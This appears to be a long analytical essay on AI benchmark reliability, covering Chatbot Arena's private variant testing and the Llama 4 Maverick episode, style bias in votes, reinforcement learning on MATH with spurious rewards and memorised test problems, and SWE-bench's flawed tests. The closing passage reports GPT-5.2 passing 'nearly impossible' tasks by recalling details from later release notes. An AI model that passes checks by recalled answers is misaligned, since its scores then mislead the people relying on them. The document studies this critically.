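*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly examines what developers could do before a model appeared in the ranking. A developer could test many variants anonymously, publish the score of one and keep the rest private. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. In the main Arena, 27 models identified themselves as Meta's, 10 as Google's and 7 as Amazon's, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their own origin.

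Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Each measured score is then the true score plus a random error, and the developer publishes the highest. For 27 independent errors with a normal distribution, the largest is on average about two standard errors above zero. With 3,000 votes per variant, that inflates the published score by about 13 points. (Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, the square root of 2 ln N, which gives 2.6 standard errors for 27 variants and overstates the effect at these numbers.)

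*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. They do, and the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose which copy to publish still benefits from it.

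The two sides disagree less about this effect than their language suggests. LMArena's own simulation put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the normal approximation gives 14. Their main dispute is about variants that differ from one another. Singh and colleagues simulated such variants and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena's technical reply, objects that this number depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. It adds that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

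The arithmetic mostly supports the Arena. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the one that measures best will score about 42 points above the average. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. But the 38 points are real only in the sense that voters would keep preferring this variant. A rival that submits a single model can't pick the best of several, and someone who wants the model for work may not share the voters' taste.

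### Training on the Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt the site sends to it, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data on its models. Singh and colleagues estimate, from shares of battles, that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at 29.7% combined, and 41 fully open-source models at 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, but the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about which models to call open.

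Old prompts are useful because people submit the same ones again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. The Arena's users also favour some topics over others. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

To find out how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Training was otherwise identical and ran for 1,300 steps. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU,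 the multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. MMLU tests facts in a format that has little to do with writing a good answer, so the models could have improved at many kinds of open-ended work without scoring higher on it. A set of realistic requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better comparison. LMArena objects instead that ArenaHard uses no human votes. This is true, although Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between rankings on ArenaHard and on the Arena. A correlation across models that weren't trained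 for the test may weaken once developers train for it.

The experiment used supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning on votes, people can't grade millions of attempts, so developers usually train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, often with the same Bradley-Terry formula, and use its prediction as the reward. Arena conversations with votes attached are suitable training data for this second model. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using Arena data to gain an advantage, but they infer this from the incentives and have no direct evidence.

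### Llama 4

The best-documented case of a model tuned for this kind of vote is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In its April 2025 release announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised an "experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The version people could download was different. After users noticed, the Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking, and it came 32nd, behind several models that had been available for months, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

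Meta told reporters that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The Arena said in a statement, also on Willison's blog, that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and the ranking labelled the model "Experimental".

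Luck in choosing among 27 variants adds only about 13 points, too few to explain a drop of 30 places. The two versions evidently behaved differently, and voters much preferred one of them. The episode shows how much a model's rank can depend on tuning for conversation, but Meta did not explain how it had tuned the preferred version, so there is little evidence about which training method produced the higher rank.

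### Length, layout and tone

The Decoder reported that the Arena's team replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* by saying it was "a positive thing" if testing and data helped models optimise for millions of people's preferences. How positive this is depends on what those people prefer.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) had already added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Arena's Bradley-Terry formula. Each feature gets its own coefficient, as if it were another competitor, so the models' scores exclude the average benefit of, say, writing more. The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, because 20 extra words matter more in a short reply than in a long one.

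Length mattered far more than layout, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three layout features. If the features are in units of their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models, equivalent to 43 points on the Arena's scale. With the correction, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick later fell from 2nd to 5th under the same correction, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

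The correction can also remove credit a model deserves. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, and the formula can't separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials. The formula corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a developer who trains on votes may gain from other features instead.

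In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time. When the Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as style, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped and Claude 3.7 rose. I would not read the 63.7% as the effect of cheerfulness, because cheerful models may also be better models. In the full regression, which accounts for each model's strength, the coefficients for tone were small compared with the one for length. The page's example of a negative answer also gets a simple riddle about brothers and sisters wrong, so a voter could have rejected it for the error alone.

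Voters may not check the facts, which is a more serious problem for people who use a model for real work. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena voters usually have little reason to look up a reference or to maintain the code a month later, so faults that appear only in use will rarely affect the vote. Training on votes can therefore favour answers that look finished, much as training on thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o more agreeable.

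Still, style is only part of what people vote for. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a draft paper on demand for language models that improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding. Voters are probably better at judging code they can run than claims they would have to look up.

### New rules and new measures

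The Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, if it first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. An earlier version of the policy, from LMArena, required 2,000 new votes for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an inflation of 13 points to about 8, and further votes would reduce it more. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers who list a model before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the public model differs, the Arena removes it from the ranking until it has been tested again. This rule would have caught the Llama 4 discrepancy.

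Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant and limiting each developer to a small number, such as three at a time. The current rules still let developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests, expressly to help them improve their models.

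In June 2026, Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that every major lab used the Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This gives the Arena a financial reason to keep developers happy, though it also needs rankings that people trust. For the week of 16–22 November, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese news site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the formula above, Gemini would win only about 53% of votes between the two. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, so a small stylistic advantage could decide their order.

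For longer tasks, the Arena's Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, supplements votes with measures of behaviour, such as whether users download the files a model produces or have to ask again. One of these measures, steerability, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that got everything right the first time earned no credit, and one that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the company changed the measure in September 2026 to cover every turn it could judge. Until then, a developer who used it as a reward would have rewarded models for recovering from mistakes but not for avoiding them.

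## School and competition mathematics: what test scores mean after training

Mathematics benchmarks score answers against a key instead of by votes. MATH contains 12,500 competition problems and GSM8K 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each has a training set and a test set, and developers should keep the test set out of training. A high test score is supposed to show that a model can solve problems it was not trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They trained some models on the training set and deliberately trained others on the test set, and after reinforcement learning the two groups scored almost the same.

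### Training on the test itself

The main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. The researchers trained them with GRPO, using five attempts per question and a reward for the final answer only. They added two benchmarks to MATH and GSM8K: DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and HeadQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. They call the model that trained on the test set the oracle, and they measure its lead with the Oracle Performance Gap:

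gap = (oracle's test score − ordinary model's test score) / oracle's test score

On MATH, the larger oracle scored 74.00% and the ordinary model 74.04%, so the gap is (74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00, or −0.05%. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results, in per cent, with each trained score averaged over ten runs:

| Benchmark | Before training | After 10% of the training set | After the whole training set | After the test set | Gap |
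|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

The gap stayed at or below about 1.1% when the researchers switched to the DAPO algorithm, to Meta's Llama-3-8B and to three other sets of reasoning questions.

With supervised training, by contrast, the larger model scored 42.00% on MATH after training on worked solutions to the training problems and 64.20% after training on the test set, a gap of (64.20 − 42.00) / 64.20 = 34.6%. Chen and colleagues regard such a gap as normal, and conclude from its absence in reinforcement learning that the test problems resemble the training problems too closely for a good score on "unseen" problems to be much evidence of generalisation.

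The model scored 68.80% before any of this training, and supervised training made it worse even at problems whose answers it had just studied. The supervised comparison is therefore between two models that training made worse, so the gap between them is a poor standard for the gap to expect when training works.

The oracle also falls short of the upper limit its name suggests. After up to five training passes over the test set, it still failed 26% of the problems. In supervised training the model imitates text that includes the answer, but in reinforcement learning it gets only a grade for its own attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, about 77% of groups of five attempts will contain no correct answer. The model learns nothing from those groups, and it can hardly memorise an answer it never produces. Part of the gap is therefore missing because of how reinforcement learning works,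 and would be missing on a well-designed benchmark too.

In CoinRun, a small gap between training and test scores was a good sign, because it showed that an agent could handle new levels from the same generator. MATH scores also still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. After identical training, the smaller Qwen model scored 64.62%, more than 9 points below the larger one.

### Harder, more distant and altered problems

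Chen and colleagues support their interpretation with three stress tests. In the first, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then trained a separate model on each level. The five larger models had almost identical average scores across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the model trained on it scored 64.0%, while the one trained on the easiest problems scored 52.0%, no better than before training. They conclude that averages hide real differences and that benchmarks should report each level separately.

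The 64.0%, however, comes from the same problems the model had trained on. In a second experiment with new problems, the model trained on the hardest level scored 52.5% on that level, against 50.0% for the original model. Scores in this experiment come in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 problems per level, so the difference is a single problem. The researchers also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on this same test. The smaller model gained much more from training on the hardest level, rising from 22.5% to 47.5% on new hard problems. But before training, it had solved 43.5% of the hard problems in the first experiment, so the 22.5% may have been low by chance.

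If the larger model's results hold up, they also complicate the claim that seeing the test brings no advantage. Training on a set of hard problems raised the score on those problems by 12 points, but on new, equally hard problems by only 2.5. This advantage from seeing the test, the oracle gap, may well exist for hard problems but disappear in the average.

The second stress test varied the subject matter. The researchers converted 44,785 problems into numerical representations of their meaning, trained a model on 2,000 closely related ones, and tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from these. Relative to the original model, the larger one gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, then 6.50, 5.00 and 1.25, and lost 2.50 on the farthest. The smaller one went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. A loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems out of 80, hardly the collapse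 that the paper describes. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that narrow training helps mostly with similar problems. (Whether practice at mathematics helps with law, medicine or finance is a separate matter.)

For the third test, Gemini rewrote MATH problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied. One altered problem is to count the divisors of 12, or 2² × 3. The usual method adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, giving 3 × 2 = 6. The altered rule is to add the results instead, which gives 5, but the model answered 6. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

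Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows and does not reason. The result shows a real weakness, but they give no score for the Qwen models before reinforcement learning, which may have ignored the new rules at least as often. Answering 41% of such problems correctly also takes more than recitation, because the model must apply an unfamiliar rule.

### Rewards from a coin toss

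The gap may also be missing because reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities the models already had, in which case it would matter little which problems they practised on. In the table above, a tenth of the training set produced at least 90% of the improvement on every benchmark except GSM8K, which supports this explanation. It is hard to believe that a model learned enough medicine from a few multiple-choice questions, graded only right or wrong, to raise its score by 20 points.

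An experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The first version of the paper also reports gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of the answer and 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

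With random rewards, a word's advantage is as likely to be negative as positive, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one step can move the model. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, say 20%, clipping removes any update that would move it further in the same direction. The remaining random updates lower probabilities that have risen too far and raise those that have fallen too far.

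This limit affects likely and unlikely words differently. A word with a probability of 0.85 would be pushed down only if its probability rose above 1.02, which is impossible, so it can only be pushed up. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and usually stays between them. Over many training steps, the model does more of whatever it was already likely to do. In this case, the model already wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of answers, and that share rose to more than 90%.

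Much of the 21-point gain may only make up for a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found that a prompt with no useful content raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several reinforcement learning papers, including the one that reported the 21-point gain, give starting scores below those in official releases or standardised tests. They argue that training should at least beat what better prompting achieves without it. The same objection applies to the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, since that run began from the same low score.

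Shao and colleagues found that rewards of this kind often did nothing for other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and warned against testing training methods on Qwen alone. The more recent *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the effect is not limited to Qwen. The researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 random text in place of questions, with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, and rewarded its answers by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

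### Memory of the test

Some of the ability the models already had may have come from memorising test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. In one example, a related Qwen model received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then the correct answer, 7.

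Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the truncated problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but none from the 2025 edition, which came out after the model, and none from LiveMathBench, a new collection. A model that was merely good at guessing how competition problems continue would have completed some of the newer problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination from close similarities between MATH's training and validation sets.

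To find out whether memory explained the coin-toss gains, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have met before. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. They therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

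with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 100.5 where 100 is correct earns about 0.75. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards led to unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards work on MATH-500 because they help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. The memorisation is well established, but the problems in the arithmetic experiment differed from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. Long calculations need accuracy at each step, and a habit that helps with competition problems, such as setting out the reasoning as code, may not help with them. The review *Checking the Checkers*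 (2026) reports that the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, although that test has only 30 problems and is much harder than MATH-500.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that spurious rewards can also help without contamination, and the random-text experiment with OLMo 2 is consistent with this. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Random rewards probably reinforce the outputs a model is already likely to produce, which for Qwen on MATH-500 include memorised solutions.

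Chen and colleagues argue that leaked problems can't explain the missing gap between their oracle and ordinary models, because training improved on the original model. The improvement doesn't rule out leaks, since training can also make a model better at retrieving what it has memorised. Their results with Llama-3-8B are better evidence against that explanation. The oracle and ordinary models scored 43.82% and 43.75% on MATH, and Wu and colleagues found little sign of memorised MATH problems in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so a gap near zero evidently doesn't require contamination. Chen and colleagues did not include a run with coin-toss rewards, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on correct grading.

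### What the base model can do in many attempts

If training only brings out existing abilities, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1, the average success rate in a single attempt, is 16%. In 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve A at least once, and it has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@128 is about 96%. Now suppose training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@128 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

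Yue and colleagues found this pattern on all six mathematics benchmarks they used, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and with Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that lead, because Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models could complete almost none of Minerva's truncated problems. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

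With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Both models had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. This makes luck an unlikely explanation on GSM8K, though the check on the harder AIME problems covered only a handful. (An answer key can't make this distinction, which is one reason for grading the steps as well.)

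The comparison provides little evidence about which model is more useful. Someone who asks a question once needs that one answer to be right, which is what pass@1 measures, and 128 attempts are of limited value without a way to tell which one is right. The comparison does matter for the claim that reinforcement learning teaches new ways of reasoning, where the main objection concerns the length of training. One of the programming models in the study trained for 832 steps, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues restrict their conclusion to current methods and name continued scaling as one possible way past the limit.

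*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why more training alone might not be enough. The model never solves problems beyond its current limit, so they provide no successful attempts to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, can move that limit. XLand and the puzzle generators used the same principle when they raised the difficulty as the model improved.

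The arithmetic experiment is also evidence that training can add something. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Wu and colleagues think it learned to chain together single calculations that it could already do accurately. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models overtook the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the best-of-16 mark even with correct rewards, so the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the method.

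For models of this size and training runs of this length, most of the improvement on MATH probably comes from using existing abilities more reliably. That would explain why practising on the test set rather than the training set makes so little difference. The improvement still has value, but a rise from 69% to 74% is poor evidence that the model has learned new mathematics. The experiments don't show what much longer training does for much larger models.

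### Equal practice before the comparison

Scores that depend so much on preparation make it hard to compare models from different developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, short of training on the test items themselves. Their comparison of older and newer models rests on a simple formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

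A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. On GSM8K this lead was 19 points, and it almost disappeared after equal practice. The researchers found the same effect on five other benchmarks, including the hardest level of MATH, and in 36 models trained to follow instructions or chat.

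Their remedy is to give every model the same ample practice at the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training 1,464 separate versions. It then compared how different benchmarks ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. With practice, it was 0.76, or 88%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

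The tables in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* contain a possible example of how much this can matter. Before training, the smaller Qwen model scored 54.96% on HeadQA and the larger one 52.24%. After both had practised on the training set by reinforcement learning, the larger one led by 8 points, 75.20% to 67.24%. Someone choosing a model to adapt for such questions would have picked the wrong one from the first pair of scores. (The paper gives exactly the same two starting figures for its supervised oracles, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.)

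Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note three drawbacks of equal practice: the evaluator has to pay for the extra training, suitable data may be expensive or not exist, and practice on a developer's private data is hard to correct for. Zhang and colleagues could use only models with up to 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. They also dropped six benchmarks on which training had odd effects, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and this probably makes their result look stronger than it is. They used supervised training, so reinforcement learning might not produce equally consistent rankings. The method also measures a model's potential after further training, while most people use models without training them further.

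### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both studies, thinks benchmarks can still rank models even if their scores mean little by themselves. He argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in a book of the same name. His main evidence comes from image recognition, where accuracy figures rarely carried over from one set of images to another but the order of the models usually did. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they trained the best-known models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

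Each of those models had trained on the benchmark's own training set before the test, so all of them had equal practice. Developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret, and Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed more. Fine-tuning every model on the same task data is meant to make practice equal again. By this standard, a 9-point lead on MATH over another model with the same preparation is informative, but a score of 74% does not measure how much mathematics a model knows.

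Hardt doesn't think this solves everything. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking face the same difficulties as voting systems, and adding a weak model can change the order of the best ones. Hardt has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) described him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

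He is most worried about models that outperform the people who evaluate them. One idea is to let models judge each other and correct their bias with a small number of reliable human labels. But according to the essay, when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Problems with a known numerical answer don't have this difficulty, because a program can check the answer however strong the model is.

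## SWE-bench: software repair graded by hidden tests

A program can also check a software repair, but it can't use an answer key because a bug usually has many correct fixes. The grader has to run the repaired code and check what it does. *SWE-bench* (2023) gets many of these checks by reusing tests that programmers had already written for their own projects. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

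### How a task is made

Each task starts from a resolved issue, which is a public report of a bug or a missing feature. The programmer who resolved it submitted the solution and new tests in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The model gets the code as it was just before that change, along with the text of the issue, and has to produce a patch, meaning a set of edits. It doesn't get the tests or the programmer's own solution, known as the gold patch.

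Two sets of hidden tests then grade the model's patch. The tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The tests in the other set already pass and should still pass after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

Many of the original tasks were unfair, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues could reasonably be read in several ways when the tests covered only one. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 of the problems reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

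### Training sets from the same recipe

SWE-bench's method for building tasks works for any project with issues, pull requests and tests, and each task ends in a pass or fail that can serve as a reward. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 Python repositories and got 64,689 candidate tasks. Getting the old code to run was harder, because each version of a project needs matching versions of other software. The researchers did this for 11 repositories, which took about 200 hours of human work, and kept a task only if the gold patch passed more tests than the old code. This produced SWE-Gym, a public training set of 2,438 tasks. None of the 11 repositories appears in SWE-bench, so training on SWE-Gym is narrow targeting without contamination.

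Pan and colleagues then collected 491 successful attempts at these tasks by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. This was supervised training that used the tests only to select examples. Some of what the model learned was quite basic. It got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of its attempts before training and 23.8% afterwards.

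Fixing issues is only one part of programming. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, compared the effects of several training sets on three tasks: fixing issues, writing a test that reproduces a reported bug, and building a library from a skeleton. All the models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Training set | Successful attempts used | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
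|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 9.01 | 8.34 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 2.77 | 9.58 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 34.4 | 4.39 | 11.56 |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.62 | 12.38 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.86 | 13.45 |

SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith consist of issue-fixing tasks. Training on SWE-Gym nearly tripled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified but reduced its ability to write tests by more than two thirds. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) published an earlier version of this comparison in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* and concluded that such training sets encourage overfitting to a narrow range of tasks. SWE-smith is a counterexample, since it improved all three scores. The sets also differ in size and in the models that produced the example attempts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the task type. It does show that a model's SWE-bench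 score can rise while a related skill either improves or gets much worse.

Hybrid-Gym contains no issue-fixing tasks. In one of its exercises, the model finds a function from a short description and adds a comment to it. Training on this and three similar exercises still raised the SWE-bench score by 25.4 points, apparently because much of the work of fixing an issue is finding the right place in a large body of code and editing it reliably. When Xie and colleagues removed the editing steps from the examples, most of the benefit disappeared. Training on SWE-bench's own 12 repositories brought no additional gain.

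The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports a run that trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, with eight attempts per task and the test results as the reward. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%, but the improvement carried over only slightly to other work with tools. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, a search benchmark from 18.1% to 19.4%, and a website benchmark from 15.8% to 17.0%. Terminal-Bench has only 80 tasks, so that gain amounts to two of them.

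### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. On 23 February 2026 it reported that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

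The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams to support type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check whether its fix works.

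In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues with one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% comes from problems chosen for their difficulty, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems. If nobody could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be

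(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

and the best model, at 80.9%, was already within three points of it. The remaining room for improvement was about 14 problems.

Models can exceed that limit. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Models may guess a conventional function name or remember it. In one such task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1, which comes from Django's later release notes.

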